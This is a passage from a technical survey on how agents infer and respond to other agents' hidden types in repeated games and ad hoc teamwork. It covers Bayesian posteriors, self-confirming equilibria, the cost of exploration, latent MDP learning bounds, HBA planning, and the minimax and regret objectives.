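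- Average overlap measures how far different types predict the same observed actions. It is 0 if no two types could have produced the same action, and 1 if the types behave identically.
- Average stochasticity measures how randomly the types act. It is 0 if they are deterministic and 1 if they choose all actions with equal probability.

The proof leaves out the prior probabilities, so the result holds only if they are equal. If the agent starts with a belief of 0.9 in type A and 0.1 in type B, and the game picks each type half the time, the sum posterior stays near 0.9 and 0.1 forever.

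If the types overlap, the sum posterior can be wrong even about a fixed type. In Albrecht and colleagues' counterexample, the other player always plays A, and the agent also considers a type that plays A or B with equal probability. After t rounds, the scores are t and t/2, so the belief in the true type stays at two thirds. The product posterior multiplies the wrong type's score by one half each round and converges to the true type. In the noisy prisoner's dilemma, the sum posterior has the same problem and settles at 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 against a tit-for-tat player.

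Albrecht and colleagues argue that designers should avoid overlapping types anyway, because similar types slow planning without adding much. They also note that overlap and randomness only need to vanish eventually, so a learning agent that experiments at first and then settles on its best actions can satisfy the condition on randomness.

Both the product and the sum posterior treat the other agents separately. Suppose there are two other agents, each of type A or type B, and the game never gives both the same type. Each agent has type A half the time, so the sum posterior gives probability 0.25 to each of the four combinations, including the two that never occur. The correlated posterior scores each combination as a whole, by multiplying the probabilities of the agents' actions within each round and adding these products over rounds. In this example, it rules out the two combinations that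 never occur.

The correlated posterior converges under the same conditions as the sum posterior. With only one other agent, the two are the same calculation, so the correlated posterior also gives two thirds in the case where the other player always plays A. With many agents, it needs much more computation. For five other agents with ten possible types each, it needs 100,000 scores, compared with 50 for the sum posterior.

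### How prior beliefs affect long-run payoff

Albrecht and colleagues tested whether the prior matters, given that a few observations can outweigh it. They used 78 repeated games in which two players each have two actions and rank the four outcomes from 1 to 4. The controlled agent considered ten possible types for its opponent, always including the correct one. Some opponents followed a randomly generated type for 100 rounds, while others learned from the controlled agent's past moves over 10,000 rounds.

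The experiments compared ten ways of setting the prior. The simplest gave all types equal probability, and another gave a random half of them almost none. Each of four "value priors" favoured types against which good play would score highly on one measure: the controlled agent's payoff, the opponent's payoff, their sum or their product. A type that scored a third higher than another received about 18 times its probability. The remaining four priors used the same measures but aimed to limit the loss from planning against the wrong type.

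The agent often identified the true type within three to five rounds, and usually within 20, but its prior could still have a statistically significant effect on its payoff long afterwards. Albrecht and colleagues explain that different priors lead to different opening moves. An opponent that adapts to those moves then behaves differently, which can change the rest of the game.

Planning further ahead could either reduce or increase this effect. An agent that looks far enough ahead can notice that its opening was poor and recover. An agent with a somewhat shorter horizon may see differences between types that a short-sighted agent would miss, and so let the prior influence its opening more. Computing time also grows exponentially with the number of rounds considered.

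Across the games, value priors that favoured types profitable for the controlled agent consistently raised its payoff, while those that favoured types profitable for the opponent raised the opponent's payoff and the two players' total. The random prior showed no consistent difference from equal probabilities, so concentrating belief on fewer types does not by itself explain the gains. Albrecht and colleagues compare the successful priors to optimism under uncertainty. The agent at first acts as if the other player were a favourable type, and it loses little if it soon discovers otherwise.

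This is good evidence that the prior matters in small games where players see each other's moves. The agent's set of possible types always included the true one, and the agent learned quickly. With a poor sensor, the prior would dominate for longer, but these experiments did not test this.

### Types that switch during play

An agent that assumes the other agent's type is fixed reacts slowly when that type changes. Suppose the controlled agent has seen ten cooperations in a row in the noisy prisoner's dilemma, and the other agent then becomes a constant defector. Each defection cancels one cooperation, so the controlled agent needs to see ten defections before it considers the two types equally likely again.

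Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues deal with this by building their table of switching probabilities (a Markov chain) into the update. After every observed action, the agent first applies Bayes' rule as before. It then spreads some of the probability to other types in accordance with the table:

μ″(j) = Σₖ μ′(k) · (probability of switching from k to j)

Suppose that the other agent changes type with probability 0.1 after each round. Seeing one cooperation still raises the belief in tit-for-tat to 0.90, but the belief for the next round is only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After a long run of cooperation, the next-round belief levels off at about 0.89. A single defection then lowers it to 0.48, and a second one to 0.17.

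Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues prove that, if every switch in the table is possible, no type's probability falls below the smallest switching probability. The agent therefore never rules out a type, and the division by zero that breaks the product posterior does not occur in the example with types A and B. However, the agent must know the switching probabilities in advance, whereas the sum posterior can estimate how often each type occurs if the types are easy to tell apart.

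Switching also limits how much history the agent needs to remember, because old evidence gradually loses its value. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues use this to replace the exact belief with a finite-state machine. Each state stands for one approximate belief, and each observed action moves the machine to another state. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with four policies, one such machine has only 11 states. The loss in reward is at most proportional to the error the designer allows in the belief.

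The method needs more memory when the opponent switches policy less often. In one set of rock-paper-scissors tests, the number of states rose from 6 to 20 to 80 as the chance of a switch per round fell from 0.5 to 0.4 to 0.3, and the construction failed at 0.2. For a fixed error tolerance, the method is therefore best suited to opponents that change policy often.

### Naming the type and predicting its next action

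An agent can use its belief to name the other agent's type or to predict what the other agent will do next, and it can do well at one of these while doing badly at the other. To predict the next action, the agent averages over everything it does not know:

P(b | h) = Σ_s Σ_g Σₖ μ(s, g, k) · ρₖ(b | g)

In the noisy prisoner's dilemma, an agent that has just cooperated and is 90% sure it faces tit-for-tat predicts cooperation with probability 0.82. Knowing the type for certain would raise this only to 0.90, because the other agent still makes mistakes. In Albrecht and colleagues' example of permanent defection, by contrast, the agent predicts every later move correctly but remains unsure of the type.

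Human partners may have no true type to infer. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues built their policies for furniture assembly and eye surgery by grouping similar action sequences in training data, so nobody can check which policy a new person is following. They instead measured the average probability that the agent's belief gave to the person's actual next action. It was about 0.4 for furniture, which had 32 possible actions, and just over 0.5 for surgery, which had 41. Uniform guessing would score about 0.03 and 0.02.

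Better information about who is present does not necessarily lead to better decisions either. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues, 2023) studied teams whose members come and go, partly out of the controlled agent's sight. The agent learned to summarise its observations instead of computing the exact belief. Particle-filter methods best encoded whether unseen teammates existed, but neural networks trained to compress and reconstruct information earned higher rewards because they represented the state of the world and the teammates' actions more accurately.

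An agent that chooses only once just needs to predict how its opponent will act. Ganzfried and Sun prove that a strategy's expected payoff against a distribution of opponent strategies equals its payoff against the average of those strategies. An agent that will play further rounds needs to know more than this average, because two types that are equally likely to cooperate next may respond differently to what the agent does now.

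## Types that the agent's observations cannot separate

An agent that has cooperated in every round of a prisoner's dilemma cannot tell whether the other agent always cooperates or plays tit-for-tat. Both types cooperate for as long as the agent does, so each observation is equally likely under either type, and further rounds of cooperation leave their relative probabilities unchanged.

Two types j and k are observationally equivalent under the controlled agent's policy π if they give every history the same probability:

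P(h | π, j) = P(h | π, k) for every history h

The definition depends on the policy π, so two types that are equivalent under one policy can be easy to separate under another. The table below adds a third type, the grim policy, which cooperates until the controlled agent first defects and then defects for the rest of the game. The table lists the other agent's first four moves (C for cooperate, D for defect) when nobody makes mistakes.

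| Controlled agent's moves | Always-cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Grim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C C C C | C C C C | C C C C | C C C C |
| D D D D | C C C C | C D D D | C D D D |
| D C C C | C C C C | C D C C | C D D D |

An agent that always cooperates cannot distinguish between an unconditional cooperator, tit-for-tat and grim. If it always defects, it can identify an unconditional cooperator in round 2, but it still cannot separate tit-for-tat from grim. Those two differ only in whether they forgive, so the agent has to defect and then cooperate to tell them apart.

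Some types are equivalent under every policy. If the agent's history includes its rewards, each policy has the same expected return against all such types, so the agent loses nothing by confusing them. If the agent doesn't see its rewards, confusing them can greatly reduce its return. In the version of the matching game that hides moves and payoffs until the end, the best actions against the two types are opposite, and nothing the agent does will reveal which type it faces.

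Types that are equivalent only under the agent's current policy pose a different problem, because another policy may earn far more against one of them. Over 100 rounds, constant cooperation earns 100 against both tit-for-tat and an unconditional cooperator. Constant defection would earn 200 against the unconditional cooperator, but an agent that never defects gets no evidence that it could earn more.

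### Wrong beliefs that play never tests

Suppose the agent is certain that it faces tit-for-tat, but the other agent always cooperates. It plays its best response to tit-for-tat, cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last. Everything it observes is consistent with its belief, but it earns 101 instead of the 200 it could have earned by always defecting.

Game theorists call a stable situation of this kind a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines it by two conditions. Each player's strategy must be a best response to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs must be correct about everything that happens in play. Players can still be wrong about how the others would respond to a move that nobody makes. In a Nash equilibrium, each strategy is a best response to the others' actual strategies. When the other agent follows a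 fixed policy, only the controlled agent has to satisfy the two conditions.

A false belief can also prevent cooperation. Suppose the other agent plays a suspicious version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection, and the controlled agent believes it will always defect. Both then defect for 100 rounds and score nothing. If the controlled agent had cooperated once, it would have lost one point, and the other agent would have cooperated in the next round.

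An agent that observes less can hold more false beliefs without seeing evidence against them. *Learning to Play Bayesian Games* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 2002) extends the definition of self-confirming equilibrium to players who have hidden types and receive only private signals after each round. Each player's beliefs then only have to predict the correct distribution of that player's own signals. If players instead see everyone's actions and types after each round, the self-confirming equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria in which all players share the correct prior.

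In one of their examples, a single player is randomly Timid or Brave in each round and chooses In or Out. Out yields 0. For a Timid player, In yields 2 or −1 depending on a hidden coin toss, which averages 0.5. A Brave player gains from In either way, so it always chooses In and learns that the coin is fair. But the player may believe that the coin always lands on the −1 side when it is Timid. It then chooses Out in those rounds and never discovers the mistake. If it knew that the coin does not depend on its type, its experience as a Brave player would correct the belief.

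Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, point out an asymmetry between two kinds of error. A false belief that makes a bad action look good tends to correct itself, because the player tries the action and sees the result. A false belief that makes a good action look bad can last indefinitely. In their example, an international agency decides whether two countries should grant monopolies to a foreign investor:

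- If both countries grant monopolies, the investor puts money into both, and the total gain in each is 3.
- If only one does, the investor moves everything there, and the other country gets nothing.
- If neither did, the investor would put money into both, and the gain in each would be 4.

The agency has data only on the first two cases, because one government occasionally refuses to follow its policy but both never refuse at once. It wrongly concludes that a country without monopolies gains nothing. If each government refused independently 10% of the time, both would refuse in 1% of cases, and the agency would slowly discover its error. An agency that knew the investor's payoffs could work out the third case without trying it. Knowing what another agent wants can therefore replace testing how it behaves, provided that the other agent acts on its interests.

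Fudenberg and Levine expect more patient players to experiment more. But even very patient players may keep false beliefs about play two or more steps away from what they usually do. Similarly, an agent in the prisoner's dilemma could defect once, see the other agent defect in return, and decide that it faces the grim policy. It would then defect for good and never learn whether the other agent would have forgiven it.

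### The price of a test

Let p be the probability that the other agent always cooperates, and suppose that it otherwise plays tit-for-tat. Over 100 rounds, the controlled agent can test it as follows:

1. Defect in round 1.
2. Cooperate in round 2, and note what the other agent does in that round.
3. If the other agent cooperated in round 2, defect for the rest of the game. If it defected, cooperate for the rest of the game.

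Against an unconditional cooperator, this earns 2 + 1 + 98 × 2 = 199. Tit-for-tat defects in round 2 in response to the agent's first defection, then returns to cooperation because the agent cooperated in round 2, so the total is 2 − 1 + 98 = 99. The expected return is 199p + 99(1 − p) = 99 + 100p, which is higher than the 100 from constant cooperation when p exceeds 1%.

If the other player is either an unconditional cooperator or grim, then once the agent has defected, its best continuation against both types is to keep defecting. The first defection reveals which type the agent faces, but knowing this doesn't change what it should do next. Testing therefore means defecting in every round, which earns 200 against an unconditional cooperator and 2 against grim. If p is the probability that the other player is an unconditional cooperator, the expected payoff is 2 + 198p, which exceeds the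 100 from always cooperating only when p is above 98/198, or about 49.5%.

| Plan | Return against always-cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Against grim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Test as above | 199 | 99 | −97 |
| Always defect | 200 | 2 | 2 |

If the agent also defects in the last round whenever it would otherwise cooperate, the thresholds become 1.01% and 50%. The length of the game matters more. With n rounds and no special last move, the thresholds are 1/n against tit-for-tat and (n − 2)/(2n − 2) against grim. As n grows, the possible loss from testing for tit-for-tat becomes very small relative to the possible gain, but the threshold for grim rises towards one half because the cooperation the agent could lose grows as fast as the possible gain.

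The agent cannot tell in advance which of these tests it is about to run, because tit-for-tat and grim also look the same to an agent that cooperates. The test designed for tit-for-tat earns −97 against grim, since the agent takes the defection in round 2 as a sign of tit-for-tat and then cooperates for 98 rounds while grim keeps defecting. A more careful plan stops cooperating if the other agent defects again in round 3, which raises the total against grim to 0. But if the other agent has a 10% chance of being always-cooperate, 80% of being tit-for-tat and 10% of being grim, this plan earns 99.1 on average, slightly less than constant cooperation.

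One reason not to explore at random is that some tests cannot be undone. Learning programs often explore by taking an occasional random action. An agent that defects at random in 5% of rounds has a more than 99% chance of provoking a grim opponent within 100 rounds.

Carmel and Markovitch developed an alternative. In *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (1997), they found that exploration could significantly improve an agent that learns a model of its opponent in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Their follow-up, *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally* (1998), replaces the single model with a probability distribution over several. The agent looks ahead and values each action by how much it adds, in the long run, to the agent's payoff and its knowledge of the opponent. This method did better than other ways of exploring in the same game. An agent that looks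 ahead can account for the payoff it would lose by provoking a grim opponent before deciding to defect, but only if the grim policy is among its models.

### Learning the types over many episodes

In these calculations, the agent knows how each type behaves and only has to find out which one is present. A learner may also have to learn how each type behaves, using many episodes in which the type is drawn at random and never revealed. If the learner can observe the state of the world, this means learning a latent Markov decision process with M component processes, one for each type.

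Kwon and colleagues prove that the number of episodes this takes can grow exponentially with M. With S states and A actions, the worst case is of order (SA)^M, or more exactly (SA/M)^M / ε² episodes to come within ε of the best possible return.

Their hard case works like a combination lock with M digits, where each of the agent's A actions enters one possible digit. An episode has M steps and runs one of M processes, each with equal probability. At each step before the last, the process either continues or reaches a dead end, where the agent gets no reward. Process 1 continues only if the agent enters the correct digit. It gives a reward of 1 if the whole code is correct, while the other processes never give a reward.

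Kwon and colleagues choose the other processes to hide all clues about the code. At each step before the last, exactly one of the processes that could still be running ends, whatever the agent does. At step 1, for instance, the correct digit ends process M and any wrong digit ends process 1. The agent sees only that some episodes end early, which happens equally often for every code. A code with one wrong digit therefore produces the same observations as a code with every digit wrong. With six processes and ten actions, there are a million codes, and the correct one earns a reward in only one episode in six.

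The result carries over to games because Zhu and Lin's construction turns any such set of processes into an opponent with M unknown types. This is a worst-case result, and the number of episodes needed is exponential in the number of types, not in the length of the episode. For processes without randomness, Kwon and colleagues give a method that needs about H(SA)^M episodes of length H, ignoring slower-growing factors. If the same action in the same state has different outcomes in two episodes, each outcome rules out at least one process. The agent can rule out at most M − 1 processes before only one remains.

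### Labels after each episode

Suppose the learner receives the policy identity k at the end of each episode. The agent must act without knowing k, so the highest value it can achieve is still V_hidden. But the learner can now sort its records by the process that generated them.

This is enough to open the lock one digit at a time. When the label shows that an episode came from process 1, the learner knows whether the first digit was correct, because process 1 continues only if it was. After finding the first digit, the learner can search for the next. With six digits and ten actions, it needs fewer than 60 episodes of process 1, or on average fewer than 360 episodes in total, compared with a million possible codes.

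Kwon and colleagues prove a guarantee for this case without assuming anything about how different the processes are. Their algorithm keeps separate counts for each process and encourages exploration by adding a bonus to the estimated reward of actions it has rarely tried. After K episodes, its total shortfall is at most of order HS√(MAHK), ignoring logarithmic factors. This shortfall is measured against what the available planning method could achieve if it knew all the processes. The average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, and the bound grows with √M instead of exponentially in M.

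They also tried the algorithm on random problems with seven processes, 15 states, three actions and 30 steps. With labels, it reached the optimal policy. Without labels, it had to estimate which process had produced each episode. It did as well as with labels when its initial model of the processes was good, but when that model was poor, it settled on a wrong model and a worse policy.

### How far apart the types must be

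A learner doesn't need labels if it can infer the process from the episode itself. Kwon and colleagues therefore introduced a separation condition, which requires any two processes to differ by at least δ in their response to every action in every state. Their guarantee also required an episode length that grew in proportion to 1/δ⁴, and either a good initial model or further assumptions that let the learner build one.

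Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, removed the need for an initial model and reduced the required length to order 1/δ². They measure δ as the largest difference between the probabilities that two processes give to any set of next states. For example, δ is 0.5 if one type cooperates with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.4. After n steps, the chance that the most probable process is the wrong one is at most

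M · exp(−δ²n / 2)

For ten types and an error of 1%, this guarantees success after 56 steps if δ is 0.5, and after 1,382 steps if δ is 0.1. With 20 types, the first figure rises only to 61. The number of steps therefore depends much more on how similar the types are than on how many there are.

The table compares the results, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors in the number of episodes. The first two rows come from Kwon and colleagues, who allow a reward of up to 1 per step. The last two come from Chen and colleagues, who limit the total reward per episode to 1, so ε is on a different scale in those rows.

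| What the learner has | Episode length H | Episodes needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No labels and no separation | M steps or more | At least (SA/M)^M / ε² in the worst case |
| A label after each episode | Any | H³S²MA / ε² are enough |
| Separation δ, no labels | Above about 10 · log(MS/εδ) / δ² | M²S⁴A²H⁴ / ε² are enough |
| Separation δ, no labels | Below a constant times log(M/ε) / δ² | No polynomial number is always enough |

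The last two rows nearly meet, so for separated processes the necessary episode length is almost settled. These figures count episodes, not computing time.

Short episodes are hard because individual types may differ without giving the agent useful information. Chen and colleagues take a hard problem like the lock and split each process into many copies, each with a slightly different side signal. Any two copies differ by at least δ, so the condition holds. But the copies of one process together produce almost the same signals as the copies of another. Until the agent has seen enough signals to recognise a single copy, it learns almost nothing about which of the original processes it is in.

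The agent needs time left in the episode after it identifies the type, so that it can learn how that type behaves. Chen and colleagues show this for types that the agent can always identify with certainty once it has seen N states. Episodes of 2N steps are enough for efficient learning, but if episodes are n steps shorter, the number of episodes needed can grow as A^(n−1). Their proof divides each episode into one part for identifying the type and another for learning its behavior.

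The separation condition excludes the prisoner's dilemma that introduced this problem. If the agent has just cooperated, an unconditional cooperator and tit-for-tat respond identically, so δ is zero. Chen and colleagues also consider a weaker condition, that the processes differ under some optimal policy. If the alternative is tit-for-tat and p is above about 1%, the optimal policy begins with a test, so the weaker condition holds. If the alternative is grim and p is below one half, the optimal policy cooperates until the last round and never separates the types, so the condition fails. Even when the weaker condition holds, their guarantee requires the learner to know in advance a policy that reveals the differences between the types.

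*RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (2024) does not require a separation condition. It treats the number of processes, M, as a fixed constant and assumes episodes of more than 2M steps. Its claim of tractability is compatible with the lower bound of Kwon and colleagues, because (SA)^M is polynomial in S and A once M is fixed. Learning may be practical with two or three types, but each additional type can still multiply the amount of data needed.

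More recent results concern a learner that only watches. If the controlled agent follows a fixed policy that depends only on the visible state, each opponent type produces a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the present one. *Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains* (Lee, Jedra and colleagues, 2025) studies how accurately an algorithm can sort unlabelled sequences by the chain that produced them. It proves a lower bound on the error rate and gives an algorithm that comes close to it. The bound depends on how much the chains differ in each state, weighted by how often they visit that state, so a large difference in a rarely visited state contributes little.

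*Consistency of Optimal Matching-based Clustering for Mixtures of Markov Chains* (2026) analyses methods that group sequences by how much editing it takes to turn one into another. These methods become reliable as the sequences grow longer and more numerous, provided that sequences from different chains are further apart than sequences from the same chain. A designer could use them to discover types in recordings of past games, but what they can find depends on the policy the controlled agent followed in those games. If the agent always cooperated, the recordings of unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players are identical, so no method can separate the two types.

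## Choosing actions while several types remain possible

An agent that has a belief about the other agent's type still has to choose an action. A simple rule is to pick the most likely type and play the best response to it, but this can go wrong even when the belief is exactly right. Suppose the other agent is of type A or type B, and the controlled agent has three actions:

| Action | Payoff against type A | Payoff against type B | Expected payoff if A has probability 0.6 |
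| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| b | −10 | 10 | −2 |
| c | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose action a yields 10 against type A and −10 against type B, action b yields the reverse, and action c yields 4 against either type. If p is the probability of A, the expected value of a is 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10, which is more than 4 only when p is above 0.7. By symmetry, b is best only when p is below 0.3. For any belief in between, the agent should choose c, even though it would never choose c if it knew the type. At p = 0.6, for example, c is worth 4 and a is worth only 2.

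### Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy extend this calculation to games with many steps in a method called Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA). The second name refers to Richard Bellman, whose equation sets the value of an action equal to its immediate payoff plus the value of the best continuation. The designer supplies a set of possible types, and the agent sees all states and actions. Before each move, the agent does the following:

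1. It computes its belief μ(k) from everything that has happened so far.
2. For each of its own actions, it considers every action the other agent might take, and weights it by how likely each type is to take it and by the belief in that type.
3. For each pair of actions, it works out the payoff and the probabilities of the next states.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 from each of those states, with the imagined moves added to the history, on the assumption that it will always choose its own best action.
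5. It plays the action with the highest expected total, observes the result and starts again.

If ĥ is the imagined history and ĥ′ is the same history one step later, the calculation is

E(a | ĥ) = Σₖ μ(k) · Σ_b ρₖ(b | ĥ) · Q(ĥ, a, b)

Q(ĥ, a, b) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a, b) · [ R(s, a, b) + γ · max_a′ E(a′ | ĥ′) ]

Each type reacts to the imagined history, so the plan accounts for how tit-for-tat would retaliate against a defection. However, the belief μ(k) in this definition stays at its current value throughout the plan. A fully optimal plan would also update the belief after each imagined move, because the agent will know more by then.

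This makes a large difference when the agent has to test the other agent to learn its type. In the 100-round prisoner's dilemma against either an unconditional cooperator or tit-for-tat, an opening defection is worthwhile if the probability p of facing the unconditional cooperator is above about 1%. A plan that updates its beliefs accounts for this because it includes the later rounds, in which the agent can use what it has learned. A plan with a fixed belief counts only the 1 point gained immediately and the 2 points lost in the next round if the other agent retaliates, so the agent defects only if 1 > 2(1 − p), or p > 50%. The QMDP shortcut has the same 50% threshold because it assumes that the agent will learn the type whatever it does, and so gives no value to a test.

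Albrecht and Ramamoorthy argue that HBA is optimally efficient if each player keeps one type, the designer's set of types includes it, and the type always learns the same thing from the same history. They reason that the agent will know the type from some point on. But this does not account for payoffs lost before that point, and an agent that never takes the actions needed to tell the types apart may not reach it.

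### Approximate planning

Checking every possible future is practical only in small games. Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma can go in 4¹⁰ ways, about a million, and a laptop can check them all. With three players who each have five actions, there are 125 joint actions per step and about 10²¹ sequences of ten steps.

An agent can sample some of these futures instead. In Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's larger simulations, HBA sampled ten futures of up to 30 steps after each move, drawing types and actions from its current belief. It used the results to update a table of action values.

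Another option is to plan for only some of the possible beliefs. Kwon and colleagues describe how one such method, point-based value iteration, performs on latent Markov decision processes. If ε is the spacing between the beliefs it uses, the method loses at most εH² in reward over an episode of H steps. Its running time grows as 1/ε raised to a power proportional to the number of types. If that power equals the number of types, halving the spacing multiplies the running time by 8 with three types and by 1,024 with ten. Even finding the best policy that ignores the history and uses only the current state is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

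### HBA in simulation and against people

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested HBA in level-based foraging, a game in which players collect food on a grid. Each player and each item of food has a level, and players standing next to an item can collect it if their levels add up to at least the item's level. A player earns a reward equal to the level of the food it helps collect and loses 0.01 on every other step. The players therefore have to coordinate on which item to collect next without communicating.

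In the largest test, HBA played with two other players on a 10 × 10 grid with eight items of food. HBA considered four simple types, such as a player that always heads for the nearest food. None of these was exactly right, because the other players could see only part of the grid and some learned during the game. Each also had a 20% chance of being "defective", meaning it switched type every 10 to 30 steps.

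HBA earned over twice as much per step as three learning programs that had no list of types, and over three times as much when it gave more weight to recent moves, which let it notice changes of type sooner. It also finished about 83% of its games, compared with 73% to 75% for the other programs. Six people who played the same games finished all of them, and the best of these players earned more per step than a version of HBA that always knew the correct types. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy put this down partly to people's greater ability to plan.

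HBA was one of the programs that played rock-paper-scissors at the London science exhibition, where another 186 visitors played the prisoner's dilemma. Each visitor played one 20-round match against HBA and one against a program that learned how often its opponent chose each action. HBA's average payoff was no higher than the learning program's in either game, but it played differently:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** In over 28% of matches, HBA and the visitor both cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds. The learning program never achieved this. HBA could use its types to predict how people would react in situations that had not yet come up, while the other program had to see those situations first.
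- **Rock-paper-scissors:** HBA's winning rate was 53.7%, compared with 44.0% for the learning program. It looked only one round ahead here, so its advantage came from noticing changes in behaviour quickly. By its own estimate, visitors changed type about every 2.5 rounds.

### Choosing among trained responses

A designer can also train a response to each type in advance and let the agent choose among these responses during the game. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of making this choice. In its game, two pursuers try to catch an evader on a 25 × 25 grid before it reaches its destination. One pursuer flies above the buildings with a wide view. The other moves on the ground and sees less, but only it can catch the evader. Buildings often hide the evader, and the pursuers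 do not know where it is going.

The evader has one of nine policies, each representing a different number of steps of strategic reasoning. At level 0, it combines planned routes to its destination with random movement. Kalanther and colleagues trained each higher-level policy, for both pursuer and evader, to do well against the opponent's policy one level below. This produced nine pursuer responses, each paired with one evader policy. When used from the start of an episode, the paired responses won on average 32% more often against their own evaders than the alternatives did.

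At each time step, a selector picks one of the nine responses to supply the next move. Three selectors had the same history and the same library of responses:

| Selector | How Kalanther and colleagues trained it | How it chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline classifier | To name the evader's level, from games in which the pursuers kept one response throughout | Response paired with the most likely level |
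| On-policy classifier | To name the evader's level, from games in which it chose the responses itself | Response paired with the most likely level |
| Reward-trained selector | To earn as much as possible, by reinforcement learning | Any of the nine responses |

The reward-trained selector earned 11.2% more reward than the on-policy classifier and 19.8% more than the offline classifier. The offline classifier's accuracy began to fall after about five time steps, when its own switching had led to situations unlike those in its training data. The on-policy classifier became more accurate as the episode went on but still earned less than the selector.

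The reward-trained selector often avoided the response paired with the evader's true level. Late in the episode it chose that response about as often as a random selector would, or even less often. Kalanther and colleagues offer two explanations:

- **Identification and reward are different goals.** When several levels are still possible, the best response to the most likely one may do badly against the others, as action a does in the three-action example. A classifier's training also treats every wrong answer as equally bad, although some mistakes cost much more than others.
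- **Switching leads to unfamiliar situations.** Each response learned to play from the start of an episode. After other responses have controlled the pursuers for a while, they may be in positions that the paired response rarely met in training. It can then play badly even if the selector has named the right level.

In a test of the second explanation, a classifier-based selector played for some time before the evader's true level was revealed, and the pursuers then used the paired response for the rest of the episode. The later the reveal, the worse they did. After a long enough delay, they did worse knowing the true level than pursuers using the reward-trained selector did without knowing it. Doubt about the level cannot explain poor play after the reveal. But a longer delay also gives the weaker classifier-based selector more time to put the pursuers in a position from which no response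 could do well. Starting all nine responses from the same late positions would show whether any of them could still do well.

These results come from one environment with one kind of evader, whose level never changed during an episode. Both classifier-based methods used only the most likely level, and the study did not compare the reward-trained selector with a planner like HBA that weighs all the levels by their probability. The results are therefore evidence against acting on a single guess, but not against using beliefs in general.

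A selector is also limited to the responses in its library. If the library in the three-action example contained only a and b, no selector could earn the 4 points from c, whatever its beliefs. In the pursuit game, this restriction seems to have reduced performance little. The reward-trained selector did about as well as a policy that could choose any movement, and it needed 60% fewer training steps, not counting the training of the nine responses.

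### Average return, worst case and regret

HBA and the reward-trained selector both aim for the highest average return, which depends on how likely each type is. A designer who does not trust these probabilities can use a different objective. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, compare three:

- **Average return** is the expected return over a given distribution of types.
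- **Worst-case return** is the return against whichever type gives the lowest one.
- **Worst-case regret** is the largest gap, over all types, between the best possible return against that type and the return that the agent actually gets.

These objectives can lead to three different policies. Suppose the other agent in the 100-round prisoner's dilemma is an unconditional cooperator with probability 0.6 and otherwise grim. Once the controlled agent defects, it should never cooperate again, so it only has to decide when to start defecting.

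| First defection | Return against always-cooperate | Return against grim | Average return | Worst-case return | Worst-case regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round 1 | 200 | 2 | 120.8 | 2 | 99 |
| Round 50 | 151 | 51 | 111 | 51 | 50 |
| Round 100 | 101 | 101 | 101 | 101 | 99 |

Defecting at once gives the best average. Waiting until the last round to defect gives the best worst case, and starting to defect halfway through keeps regret low. If the unconditional cooperator's probability fell below 0.5, waiting until the last round would also give the best average. The policies chosen for worst case and regret would stay the same, because those objectives don't depend on the probabilities.

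Villin and colleagues show that the best worst-case policy is also a best response to the least favourable distribution of types. In the three-action example, any probability of A between 0.3 and 0.7 is least favourable, since the agent can then earn no more than 4 on average. However, some best responses to such a distribution do badly in the worst case. At a probability of 0.7, actions a and c are both worth 4, but a loses 10 against type B.

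Training an agent to do well in the worst case works poorly if it does equally badly against some partner whatever it does. Training then puts all the weight on that partner, and the agent learns nothing useful. Minimizing regret instead avoids this, because regret is zero when the agent cannot do any better. But measuring regret requires a best response to every partner, which takes a lot of computation when there are many partners.

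High regret does not show that a teammate is good to train with. In a small game in *ROTATE* (2025), one teammate guarantees a score of 5 whatever the agent does, while the other gives a score of 1 or 0 depending on the agent's action. Only the second teammate can cause regret, so a program that looks for partners with high regret will choose it, even though every agent scores lower with it.

Villin and colleagues trained policies for each objective in a three-round prisoner's dilemma and a cooking game in which two players deliver soup together. These are the scores with the partners used in training:

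| Training objective | Prisoner's dilemma: average / worst case / regret | Cooking: average / worst case / regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average return | 8.54 / 2.00 / 4.97 | 209.7 / 96.8 / 357.6 |
| Worst-case return | 7.69 / 3.00 / 9.00 | 266.9 / 225.3 / 266.0 |
| Worst-case regret | 8.23 / 2.26 / 3.79 | 232.0 / 144.3 / 230.7 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, where exact computation was possible, each policy did best on its own objective. The policy trained for the worst case mostly defected, because its worst partner always defects. It trained so little with cooperative partners that it did not learn how to respond to them, which explains its high regret.

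In the cooking game, the policy trained for the worst case had the highest average score, above even the policy trained to maximize the average. This could not happen if training had found the best policy for each objective. The advantage must therefore come at least partly from easier or more effective learning, perhaps because the method gave the agent more practice with the partners it found hardest. The result may not carry over to other games, since the experiment used only three training runs per method and two kitchen layouts.

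### Safe exploitation

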